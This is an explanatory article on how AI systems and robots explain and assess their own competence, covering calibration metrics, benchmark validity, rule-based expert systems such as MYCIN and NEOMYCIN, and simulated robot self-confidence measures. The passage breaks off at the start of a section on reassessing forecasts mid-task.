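# AI systems that explain and assess themselves: methods, tests of proficiency, and their validity

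## What self-explanation and self-assessment are, and how they are scored

A self-explanation is an account an AI system gives of why it produced an output or how it works. A self-assessment is a system's estimate of how well it will do, is doing or has done on a task. Engineers have built both into rule-based programs, robots and, more recently, agents that run on large language models (programs that learn from text and can plan and use software tools). People mostly want them to help decide whether to rely on the machine, check its work or take over.

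*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) uses an imagined case to show the difference between self-assessment and self-explanation. A mobile robot with an arm collects bolts and screws into bins and carries the bins to a person who builds gearboxes. At a bin full of screws, the robot calculates a low chance of success and announces, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." The person does not see the reason and asks, "Why is your confidence low?"

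The announcement is a self-assessment, which can be checked by having the robot try the lift many times and counting the drops. An answer to the person's question would be a self-explanation, and counting drops doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose the robot answers that the bin is too heavy. It may well drop the bin, even if the low figure came from glare on the camera and the weight played no part in the calculation. An explanation is *faithful* when it matches what actually produced the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. This one could be tested by removing half the screws, leaving the lighting unchanged and seeing whether the estimate rises.

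Norton and colleagues compare self-assessment with explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people, and argue that the two overlap but neither contains the other. A robot can state how proficient it is without giving a reason. It can also describe what limits its competence in general without predicting whether it will be useful in the current situation. Explanations that answer "why did it just do that?" concern past behavior, while much of self-assessment concerns the future. A machine can also act on a self-assessment without communicating it to anyone, for instance by giving up one goal and taking on another.

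### Metacognition

Metacognition is a system's monitoring of its own processing and its use of the results to control what it does. The robot is monitoring when it works out that the lift will probably fail. It controls its behaviour when it responds by trying a different grip, or by leaving the bin and asking for help.

The word "metacognition" comes from psychology, and computer scientists have a parallel tradition of programs that decide how much computation to use on a problem. Researchers use the word much more loosely for language models. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition in their survey of the field, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Some researchers mean little more than having a model revise a draft answer, while others mean a model's ability to judge its competence from its internal states. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific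 Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, want a stricter definition, under which monitoring counts as metacognitive only if later evaluation or control can use it. A confidence figure that the system prints but nothing ever uses would then be only a diagnostic reading.

That stricter definition is useful even to someone who doesn't object to looser uses of the word, because many experiments measure only monitoring, and good monitoring need not lead to good decisions. Liu and colleagues describe work in which a model carried information that predicted its own success but often failed to adapt its behaviour accordingly.

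None of this implies consciousness. Ji and colleagues define metacognition as a functional capacity, and even in people, metacognition scores can diverge from conscious experience. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a person who vividly hallucinates a target will be confident and wrong, and so will score badly on tests of metacognition despite having a real experience. Some patients with damaged vision show the opposite pattern. They report seeing nothing, yet have hunches that separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Since these scores don't settle whether a person has a conscious experience, they are unlikely to settle it for robots.

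### Proficiency

What exactly is the robot estimating? Norton and colleagues define proficiency by four factors:

- the probability that the robot will accomplish the task, and the extent to which it will;
- a time limit, or a period over which it must keep performing;
- a set of variations in the environment;
- a standard that the context supplies.

Some authors use "competency" to mean much the same thing. If a claim leaves out any of the four, it becomes hard to interpret. For example, a robot might deliver 95 of 100 bins in a well-lit room, taking ten minutes for each. A workshop that needs four bins an hour may call that proficient, but one that needs ten will not. Neither workshop can tell from this result how well the robot would work in a dim room.

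A robot can assess itself before, during or after a task, and engineers often call these assessments *a priori*, *in situ* and *post hoc*. An assessment made before the task is a prediction, which the robot or its owner can use to decline the job. One made during the task allows a change of plan. One made afterward is a judgment of what happened, which can inform the next attempt.

The assessment can also take three forms, which Norton and colleagues rank by sophistication. The simplest is a probability of success (or an expected degree of success), perhaps with its uncertainty. Next are measurements that predict proficiency or put bounds on it, such as the time the planned movement should take or the number of failed grasps so far; they catalogue many of these. The most demanding is an explanation of the causal factors behind the assessment, which is also a form of self-explanation. Not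 every problem allows all three. For example, a robot may have dropped a certain kind of bin often enough to estimate its probability of success well, yet have no model of why it drops them.

### Doing well here and doing well across the board

In-situ performance is how well a system does a particular task in a particular setting, judged while it works or from records of that work. Cross-task proficiency is how well it does across a family of similar tasks or environments, including ones it has not encountered. Inferring one from the other can be a mistake. Norton and colleagues warn, for example, that a robot that performs badly at something it had rated itself good at may lack proficiency, or may have run into circumstances outside its control.

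Robot arms that do well in a familiar setting can fail when it changes. Developers of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, commonly report scores on LIBERO, a simulated set of household manipulation tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) noticed that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to see. They made larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the goals and the surroundings, and ran three well-known models 50 times per task. Models that had scored above 90% fell to zero or close to it when objects moved or the task changed. In one trial, the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing the arm was supposed to pick up, and the arm grasped at the empty spot.

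The collapse was uneven, with Pi0.5 keeping a success rate of 0.38 on one group of tasks with moved objects, where the other two models scored 0. The models seemed to handle reworded instructions better, but Zhou and colleagues attributed most of that to memorised movements as well. The movements had barely changed when strings of nonsense letters replaced the instruction, and a model that ignores its instructions will perform the same when they are reworded.

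Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a separate test with its own set of changes, also found most models brittle, especially to changes in the camera and in the robot's own state. On that test, *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports an average of 73.0% for a model that scores 98.1% on the original LIBERO. The model scores 85.0% when the wording changes, 59.8% when the camera changes and 48.2% when the robot's state changes. These are the developers' own figures, all from simulation, and they don't show how the model would perform under the changes in LIBERO-PRO.

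Written tests have the same problem. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test's questions are only a sample of that population. NIST analysed results from 22 language models on three tests and found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who picks the higher-scoring model of such a pair may be paying for a difference that exists only on the test's questions.

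High proficiency across a family of settings also doesn't guarantee success in a particular one. A robot that always succeeds in 19 workshops but always fails in the twentieth, where the floor is uneven, would have a proficiency of 95% across the family but would be useless to the owner of the twentieth workshop. The published evidence for this kind of failure is thinner than for the reverse. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton response to draft NIST guidance, draws on more than 500 test runs of 14 leading models and finds its results consistent with field reports of agents that score well on benchmarks but do worse in deployment. It calls the findings preliminary, and they rest on only a few benchmarks.

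### Scoring an estimate

When a system gives each task a probability of success and someone records whether the task succeeded, four numbers measure how good the probabilities were. In an example with ten tasks, three succeed. Agent A gives 80% every time. Agent B gives 90% for each of the three tasks that succeed and 70% for each of the seven that fail. Agent C, included for comparison, gives 30% every time.

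| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.46 | 0.346 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

*Overconfidence* is the amount by which the average predicted success exceeds the actual success rate. A's average prediction was 0.80 and its success rate was 0.30, so its overconfidence was 0.50. B's average prediction was 0.76.

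*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and the frequency of success: of the tasks given 80%, about 80% should succeed. Expected calibration error puts predictions of similar size into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

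A has one bin with a gap of 0.50, so its error is 0.50. B has two bins. The three tasks it rated at 90% all succeeded, a gap of 0.10, and the seven it rated at 70% all failed, a gap of 0.70. B's error is therefore 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.52. C's error is zero, which is a perfect score.

C's calibration error of zero is a reason not to rely on calibration error alone. C predicts the base rate for every task, which doesn't help anyone decide which of the ten tasks to hand over. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but nobody can tell in advance which answers are right. The paper adds that the measure depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. In the ten-task example, putting all of B's predictions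 into one bin from 50% to 100% lowers its error from 0.52 to 0.46, so B scores better than A instead of worse.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. A's score is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.46, and B's is (3 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.346. Fleming and Lau set out a standard way to decompose the score into the unpredictability of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating successes from failures. The unpredictability is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three agents. A has a penalty of 0.25 and no credit. B has a penalty of 0.346 and the full credit of 0.21. C has no penalty and no credit, so its score of 0.21 is the best, even though it tells its user the least about any individual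 task.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) directly measures that sorting, which is called *discrimination*. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one success and one failure are drawn at random, the success carried the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The ten tasks give 21 such pairs. B wins all of them and scores 1.0, while A and C tie every time and score 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Only the order of the confidences matters, so B would still score 1.0 if it had given 9% and 7%.

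B is no better calibrated than A, but it separates the cases perfectly. This is of little use to somebody who sees a single "70%" and has no record to compare it with, because the figure is badly misleading. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment for roughly this reason. But somebody who has watched B for a while can learn to read 90% as yes and 70% as no, which makes B an excellent guide. A gives only one number, so relabelling it cannot separate the cases. Consistent miscalibration can be corrected, provided that it stays consistent on new tasks. *CALIBER* (2026) reports calibration error, Brier score and AUROC because confidence can match success on average and still fail to identify the failures.

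Discrimination is hard to compare between agents of different ability, a problem Fleming and Lau discuss for human subjects. Someone who guesses at random between two options cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. Discrimination therefore tends to rise as the task gets easier, and a stronger agent may get a higher AUROC without better insight into itself. Psychologists correct for this by dividing a person's discrimination by the maximum that their skill at the task would allow. A result of 0.7 means that 30% of the available evidence was lost before the confidence rating. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* likewise argues that a measure of metacognitive ability should ideally not depend on task performance or on a general tendency toward high or low confidence. The correction is hard to apply to AI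 agents because it usually needs tasks with a constrained set of answers, unlike fetching a bin or writing a program.

Developers could already report the basic scores for most question-and-answer tests, since the scores require only a confidence level and a grade for each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey.

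### Validity

A correctly calculated score can still mislead. *Validity* concerns whether a score measures what it is named for and predicts what people use it to predict.

A high score on a self-assessment test may not show self-knowledge. An agent that gets an AUROC of 0.9 on a mixture of very easy and very hard tasks may know something about its own abilities, or it may just recognise hard tasks, as an outsider could by looking at the same list. To claim self-knowledge, researchers have to look for *privileged access*, meaning information a system has about itself that an equally informed outsider could not recover. Scores for the confidence a language model states in words are also ambiguous. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that they depend both on whether the model has a usable internal signal of uncertainty and on whether it puts that signal into words accurately, so a poor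 score doesn't show which of the two failed.

The other question is whether the score predicts performance elsewhere. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this predictive validity, which for an agent means that its test result forecasts how it will do in deployment. LIBERO scores failed a mild version of that check when the objects moved. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's marks would not predict its performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

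Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they claimed to, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The standard way to validate a new test is to compare it with a trusted test of the same ability, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that few if any AI benchmarks are trusted enough for this. It instead examines whether, among 56 benchmarks, those that claim to measure similar things agree with each other more than with the rest. This is a sensible alternative, though benchmarks can also agree because they share a flaw.

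Different kinds of study test different aspects of self-explanation and self-assessment. A demonstration of a working system by its builders can establish that a machine is able to answer a question like "Why is your confidence low?" In calculation and trial, a robot computes its chance of success and attempts the task, and engineers compare the estimate with the result. Controlled tests repeat this comparison for many questions or tasks under fixed conditions, and can show how closely a model's confidence tracks its success and what makes the two diverge. To find out whether a report about an internal state depends on that state, researchers have to intervene on the model's internals and see whether the report changes. Statistical modelling uses results on known tasks to estimate performance on untried ones. User studies test whether people make better decisions when they receive an estimate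 or an explanation, since even an accurate estimate may not help them. Field records show how a system performed in real use, under conditions that test designers did not choose.

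## Demonstration systems that explain their own reasoning

Explanations are easiest to get from systems that store their reasoning in a form people can read. The classic examples are expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, was a model for much of the later work. Its rules have an if-then form. For example, if an organism is round and its Gram stain (a standard laboratory test) is negative, then it is probably *Neisseria*.

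MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looks up the rules that could identify one and checks their conditions. If a condition is still unresolved, resolving it becomes a new goal, which MYCIN pursues by trying further rules or prompting the doctor for information. As it runs, it builds a "history tree" of its goals, the rules it tried for each one and the reason any rule failed.

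*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands that use this structure. WHY moves up from the current question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to the rules or answers that established it.

In their sample consultation, question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions are already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, the rule assigns the organism to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, with a certainty of 0.8. A second WHY goes up another level. The category matters because Rule 003 uses it to work out the organism's identity. The doctor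 has now seen this chain, from the bottom up:

identity of the organism ← Rule 003 ← category ← Rule 037 ← caught in hospital? (question 15)

The doctor then asks HOW MYCIN established the point about oxygen and learns that it came from Rule 027. When the doctor asks the same about the Gram stain, MYCIN answers "You said so" and cites question 11.

MYCIN can translate any rule it is using into English with little extra work, because programmers wrote all the rules from a library of 60 building blocks, each with a fill-in-the-blanks English template. It displays the same rule that it uses in the diagnosis, so its design nearly guarantees a faithful explanation. Language models lack this advantage because they have no such readable structure.

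MYCIN's explanations were faithful only for reasoning done by its rules. MYCIN could not read its own interpreter, the code that decided which rules to try and when. Its programmers instead wrote their own understanding of the interpreter into separate routines, one for each type of question. If someone changed the interpreter and forgot to update a routine, the explanations could become wrong but sound as convincing as before. Early versions also chose drugs using ordinary program code instead of rules, and MYCIN couldn't justify those choices the way it justified its diagnoses.

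Within those limits, MYCIN could answer some hard questions, such as why it had ruled out streptococcus, which meant explaining a conclusion it hadn't reached. It found the rules that could have led to streptococcus, looked them up in the record, and reported that the only candidate, Rule 033, required a round organism, while this one was a rod. Its language processing was crude, with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, but that was enough for a narrow medical vocabulary.

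The certainties MYCIN prints look like self-assessments, but they aren't probabilities of being right. In one example, it gives 0.74 for an organism being *E. coli* and 0.7 for the same organism being bacteroides. These add up to 1.44, while the probabilities of competing answers can't total more than 1. The calibration scores used for stated probabilities therefore don't apply directly to MYCIN's certainties.

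The transcripts show that a program can produce this kind of explanation from its working rules, but not how often the explanations were wrong or incomplete, because the builders chose which exchanges to print. Formal evaluations of MYCIN tested its skill at solving medical problems, but a program can do that well and still explain itself poorly.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, discovered the weaknesses when he tried to teach medical students with it. His tutoring program, GUIDON, reused MYCIN's rules and explanations. Clancey (1981) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanations could help a student.

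One thing missing from MYCIN's explanations was the medical rationale for its rules. For example, one rule advises against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could show a student that it had applied this rule, but it couldn't explain why the rule was justified.

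The strategy behind MYCIN's rules was also missing. One rule for meningitis checks that the patient has meningitis, then that the meningitis is bacterial, and only then whether the patient takes steroids. A doctor would recognise this as working from the general to the specific, but MYCIN represents it only as the order of the clauses. In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger analyse a similar rule, which checks that the patient is at least 17 before asking about alcoholism. The age clause is meant to stop the program asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but MYCIN does not record that purpose, or that diplococcus, the organism named in the rule's conclusion, is a bacterium.

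MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it often asks one question before another only because one rule has a lower number. In those cases the order has no diagnostic rationale that an explanation could give, and a student who took it as a lesson in diagnosis would be misled.

MYCIN's explanations left out the medical reasons for its rules, but this was mostly not a failure of faithfulness. The program didn't reason about bones and teeth when it rejected tetracycline, so an explanation that mentioned them would describe the medicine accurately but the program's processing inaccurately. Similarly, Clancey found that physicians often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly hadn't been using them. He wanted MYCIN to justify its rules, which is different from describing what it did. People usually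 want both, and a system can provide one without the other.

A justification can also satisfy people without being true. Clancey's example is the old teaching that bacteria "eat" glucose. Biologists had discredited the idea, but it still helped students remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis.

### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey designed NEOMYCIN to supply the missing strategy. It stores its diagnostic method separately from its medical facts, as a hierarchy of tasks such as "test a hypothesis", each with "metarules" for carrying it out. One metarule has the program look for two candidate diseases that differ in some feature of how they develop, then ask a question that would tell them apart. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a version with 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which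 mentions medicine.

In NEOMYCIN, WHY moves up through the tasks. If the user asks WHY when the program asks whether a patient has a fever, the explanation is that the program is trying to decide whether she has an infection, which is strongly associated with fever. Ten questions later, the program asks about granulomas, a kind of inflamed tissue. The same task is running, but the explanation is different because the hypothesis is now tuberculosis and a different metarule applies. NEOMYCIN can produce these explanations because it records each task's target and the metarule that called the task. The user can also request an abstract version, which states the general principle without mentioning the patient.

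This was a real gain over MYCIN, but NEOMYCIN had a similar limit at the level of strategy. Hasling and colleagues found that it could not explain any control left in ordinary code, and they had to rewrite two low-level functions as tasks before it could explain them. They left explaining the order of the metarules and justifying them to future work. A student could therefore learn from the program that it asks general questions before specific ones, but not why that is a good idea. The early demonstration was also small, as Clancey and Letsinger ran their sample case on a stripped-down version that generally had only one or two rules for each hypothesis.

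Programmers need the knowledge that justifies a piece of code while they are writing it, but that knowledge is usually lost afterwards. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) preserves it by having an automatic programmer write the code and record how each part was derived. The automatic programmer starts from an abstract goal and breaks it down step by step, using a "domain model" of facts about the field and a set of "domain principles" about what a program should do. Suppose the model records a condition that makes a drug more dangerous, and a principle requires checking for such conditions before setting a dose. The automatic programmer writes the check and links it to both. When a user asks why the check is there, XPLAIN can follow the links back to the fact and the principle.

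Swartout used XPLAIN to rebuild major portions of an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He judged the new explanations better, but he was assessing his own system. The method also can't justify the facts and principles that people supply at the start, so if one of them is wrong, XPLAIN will write faulty code and accurately explain its reasons for writing it.

### Programs that use a model of their own reasoning

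The explanations described so far are for people. MYCIN reaches the same diagnosis whether or not anybody types WHY, so its explanation facility isn't metacognition. In the 1990s, some researchers built programs that used explanations of their own reasoning.

Michael Cox's Meta-AQUA reads short stories and tries to explain the odd events in them. In its best-known example, a police dog at an airport barks at a suitcase. According to the program's stored knowledge, dogs bark at living things, so it treats the event as an anomaly and first guesses that the dog feels threatened. The story later reveals that the dog had smelled drugs. Meta-AQUA then tries to explain why its guess was wrong by comparing a trace of its reasoning with stored patterns of reasoning failure. The cause might be, for instance, a false belief, a gap in its knowledge, or a relevant fact stored where the search couldn't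 find it. These problems need different remedies, so the program uses the diagnosis to decide what to learn.

Eleni Stroulia and Ashok Goel's Autognostic uses a more complete description of a program, called a *task-method-knowledge* model. The model describes the program's tasks and their expected inputs and outputs, the methods that split tasks into smaller ones, and the knowledge those methods use. Autognostic used such a model to monitor a route planner. If the planner returned a poor route and a user supplied a better one, Autognostic could trace back through the subtasks to find where the planner had excluded the better route. It could then change the planner's knowledge or the organisation of its tasks and run the problem again.

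Both programs go further than MYCIN because they base repairs on their explanations. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis will probably fail, so the outcome is a loose check on the diagnosis. It is only a loose check because a repair can work for unrelated reasons, and a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good repair. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes a current system that solved 87.7% of its problems even though fewer than half of its error alarms were right (a precision of 0.488). It also cites a proof that, in some classification tasks, even very accurate error detection may not lead to better answers. Both findings are reasons to test the whole loop of detection and repair as well as the diagnosis.

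A self-model also has to represent a fault in some form for the system to find it. Autognostic can trace a failure to a subtask that its model describes, but it will miss the fault if the designer left the faulty step out of the model or described how the step was meant to work instead of how it does.

Goel later used task-method-knowledge models to answer users' questions about AI agents, including agents that assist in online classes. To explain how an agent does something, the system uses the part of the model that covers that task, and in recent versions a language model puts the answer into words. This is more convenient than MYCIN's commands, but the explanation is less certain to match what the agent does. MYCIN prints the rules it executes, whereas a self-model written alongside an agent's code is documentation that can fall out of date, and the language model can introduce errors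 when rephrasing it.

### Asking a robot what it can do

Robots can also use stored descriptions of their actions to explain and assess themselves. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. An instructor questioned the robot before, during and after a short dance. The robot stores the dance as a script that lists its seven steps, the conditions that must hold before and during the dance, the expected result, and a probability of success.

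Before the dance, the instructor asks whether the robot knows how to dance, how it would do so and how likely it is to succeed. The robot answers yes, lists the arm and head movements, and gives a 0.9 probability of success. Partway through, the instructor pauses the robot, because the movements are too quick to discuss otherwise, and asks for the current, previous and next steps. The robot reads these from the record of the action in progress. When the instructor asks for the probability again after the dance, it has risen to 0.91667.

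These answers come from different sources. The list of movements comes from the script that the robot then executes, so it is faithful in the way that MYCIN's printed rules are. The researchers entered the 0.9 as a starting value. The new figure reflects experience from only one successful dance, and is calculated as if the initial 0.9 summarised five earlier attempts: (0.9 × 5 + 1) / 6 = 0.91667.

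If the robot has no success probability for a whole action, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. A basic movement it has never tried gets a default of 0.5. A new dance made of seven untried movements would get 0.5⁷, or less than 1%, however easy the movements were. Multiplying is also valid only if the steps succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for a robot that may lose its balance.

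Frasca and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The probability the robot reported during a task still covered the whole action, so it would answer 0.9 even with one step left. After a task, it could report the updated probability but not explain a failure. It also kept a single probability for each action regardless of the surroundings, although picking up an object is much harder in a cluttered space than in an open one. That probability is incomplete by Norton and colleagues' definition of proficiency.

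They call the work a proof of concept, and it succeeds as one by showing that a robot can answer questions about its abilities from the same records it uses to act. One dance can't show whether 0.9 was a good estimate, because a robot that succeeds only half the time could easily have produced the same transcript. Testing the estimate would take many dances, including some on floors where the robot might fall.

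## Robots that calculate their own proficiency: theory and trials

The Nao's programmers set its opening estimate of 0.9 by hand. A robot with a model of its task can instead calculate an estimate by simulating the task many times and examining the results.

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, which lists the states the world can be in, the actions the robot can take, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for taking it. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Solving the process means finding a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average.

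In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues use such models in a self-assessment method they call Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Their running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to catch it and steal them. Before each run, a human supervisor who doesn't know how the truck's software works has to decide whether to let it go ahead.

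The truck's confidence has five factors, each with its own question:

- *Expected outcome*: if the truck follows its policy, how good are the likely results, compared with what the evaluator will accept?
- *Solver quality*: how good is the policy, compared with one from a better planner?
- *Model and data validity*: does the model match the real roads and the real gang?
- *Alignment with the user's intent*: did the truck turn the supervisor's wishes into the right task and rewards?
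- *Past experience*: what do earlier runs, by this truck or others, suggest about this one?

Israelsen and colleagues give working formulas for only the first two. Both measure a margin, as engineers do when they design for safety. An engineer is more confident in a bridge that can carry three times its expected load than in one that can barely carry it, and less confident when the load is hard to predict.

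### Comparing simulated outcomes with a standard

To calculate the expected outcome, the truck simulates many runs under its policy and adds up the reward, z, from each. The evaluator sets z*, the lowest total that would be acceptable. The truck then works out two averages over all the runs, one for how far the results exceed the standard and one for how far they fall short:

U = average of (z − z*), counting runs below the standard as 0

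L = average of (z* − z), counting runs above the standard as 0

I_O = (U^k − L^k) / (U^k + L^k)

The indicator I_O runs from −1 (certain to fall short of the standard) to 1 (certain to exceed it). The constant k controls how sharply I_O changes near 0, and is 1 in the examples here.

In one version of the problem, the truck earns 1,000 points for reaching its destination, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and loses 100 for every time step spent on the road. A standard of z* = 0 therefore requires it to arrive within ten steps without being caught. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 simulated runs arrive after four steps, for a total of 600 points each, and that the other 400 end in capture after three steps, for −1,300 each. Then:

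U = 0.6 × 600 = 360

L = 0.4 × 1,300 = 520

I_O = (360 − 520) / (360 + 520) = −0.18

The truck usually arrives, but its indicator is negative because the penalty for a capture is larger than the reward for a delivery. If the evaluator lowered the standard to −500, U would rise to 660 and L would fall to 320, making the indicator 0.35. The truck and the road would be the same, so a supervisor who sees the indicator also needs to know the standard.

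The truck's average reward alone wouldn't show how much its results vary. Designers also tend to adjust the rewards until the robot behaves well, so the raw total may mean little to anyone else.

The indicator can still give the same score to robots with very different risks. Israelsen and colleagues give a case with two equally likely results, −5 and 25, measured against a standard of 0. U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the indicator is about 0.67. A robot with a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 198 would get exactly the same score, though many supervisors would want to treat the two robots very differently.

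The indicator also differs from the probability of success, which was 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. A simpler version ignores the size of the margins and compares only how often results land on each side of the standard. For the truck that made its delivery in 600 of 1,000 runs, this gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which converts to a 60% chance of success. Researchers can check this probability against real outcomes with the Brier score, as the group has done in some related work.

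Israelsen and colleagues tested the indicator on three simulated road networks, with 1,000 runs on each. It showed no chance of success on the first, where the truck could not avoid capture. The score was low on the second, which had few ways to the destination, and much higher on the third, which had several escape routes. The truck had an optimal policy in each case, so the low scores reflected difficult roads and not poor planning. These simulations establish that the indicator rises when a task gets easier, but they can't establish that a real truck would do as well as the simulated one.

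### Judging the planner

An optimal policy often takes too much computation to find, so the truck may have to use an approximate planner that looks only a limited number of steps ahead. A low expected outcome could then mean either that the roads are dangerous or that the planner is bad. Israelsen and colleagues show a case where the indicator drops to −1 only because the planner had not finished. The prediction was correct, since the truck would have performed very badly with that policy, but a supervisor might have attributed the low value to the roads.

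The second factor, solver quality, is meant to distinguish between these explanations. It compares the rewards from the truck's own planner (the candidate) with those from a trusted planner that has more time or computing power. The trusted planner is too slow to run on every new task, so engineers run it in advance on a set of tasks and use the results to train a *surrogate model*, which predicts how well the trusted planner would do on others.

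If μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the candidate's rewards, and μ_t and σ_t are those of the trusted planner, the calculation has three steps:

H² = 1 − √(2σ_cσ_t / (σ_c² + σ_t²)) × exp(−(μ_c − μ_t)² / (4(σ_c² + σ_t²)))

M = ± √(|μ_c − μ_t| / R) × H

I_S = 2 / (1 + exp(−5M))

H is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two reward distributions are identical and approaches 1 as they stop overlapping. R is the range of rewards in the training tasks, and it keeps tiny differences in reward from affecting the score much. M is positive if the candidate earns more on average than the trusted planner and negative if it earns less. The final indicator runs from 0 (much worse) through 1 (equally good) to 2 (much better).

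These formulas correct two apparent errors in the published version. Israelsen and colleagues reverse the sign of M, which would favor the worse planner, and they divide M by 5 instead of multiplying. With division, the indicator would be only 1.10 at M = 1, but they describe it as close to its maximum of 2 at that point.

Suppose the trusted planner averages 600 points and the candidate 200, both with a standard deviation of 400, and rewards in the training tasks span 4,000 points. H is then 0.34, M is −0.11 and the indicator is 0.74. The candidate is worse, though its results overlap heavily with the trusted planner's.

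Israelsen and colleagues tested the factor by varying how many steps ahead the planner could look. On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead performed about as well as a trusted planner that looked nine ahead, while those that looked one to three ahead were much worse. On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only those that looked 22 or 28 ahead matched it. The indicator showed that a planner that performed well on the small network would thus have been a poor choice for the larger one.

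Surprisingly, on the larger network, a planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked four to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the longer-range planners looked far enough ahead to detect danger but not far enough to find a way round it, so the truck loitered and lost points.

The comparisons on these two networks simulated both planners directly. Further tests replaced the trusted planner with a surrogate trained on 341 randomly generated road networks, and the results were broadly similar. The method relies on that surrogate for new tasks, so an error in the surrogate causes an error in the robot's assessment of its own planner.

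### Why the other three factors are hard to compute

Expected outcome and solver quality are both calculated on the assumption that the model of the task is correct. The remaining factors assess the model itself, for which a comparison is much harder to find.

Model validity is the easiest of the three to assess. The truck can log its runs and calculate how probable that log would be if its model were right. But it has no log before its first delivery on a new network, when a supervisor would most like to know whether the model is right. Standard statistical tests also need explicit transition probabilities, which many robots have only implicitly, inside a simulator or a neural network. Testing the fit of such models is still an open problem.

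Alignment with the user's intent depends on whether the rewards reflect the supervisor's preferences and whether the model includes everything that matters to her. Existing methods for inferring preferences from behaviour could help with the first. But if she cares about potholes and the model omits them, adjusting the rewards will not fix the problem. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can measure such coverage. Any measure would also have to give the same score to every model that describes the task equally well, and there are infinitely many of those.

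The difficulty with using past experience is deciding which experience is relevant. Suppose high fuel prices lead the gang to replace long chases with ambushes at places that are hard to escape from. The truck's model doesn't include this change, but another company's trucks may already have encountered it. To use their records, the truck would need to judge how similar a bread delivery across town last month is to a doughnut delivery today. Norton and colleagues say that any robot that uses its past performance as a forecast must make the same kind of judgment.

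### Reassessing when something surprising happens

A forecast made before the truck leaves can go out of date on the way. The truck could rerun its simulations at every step, but this would waste a lot of computing if nothing relevant had changed.

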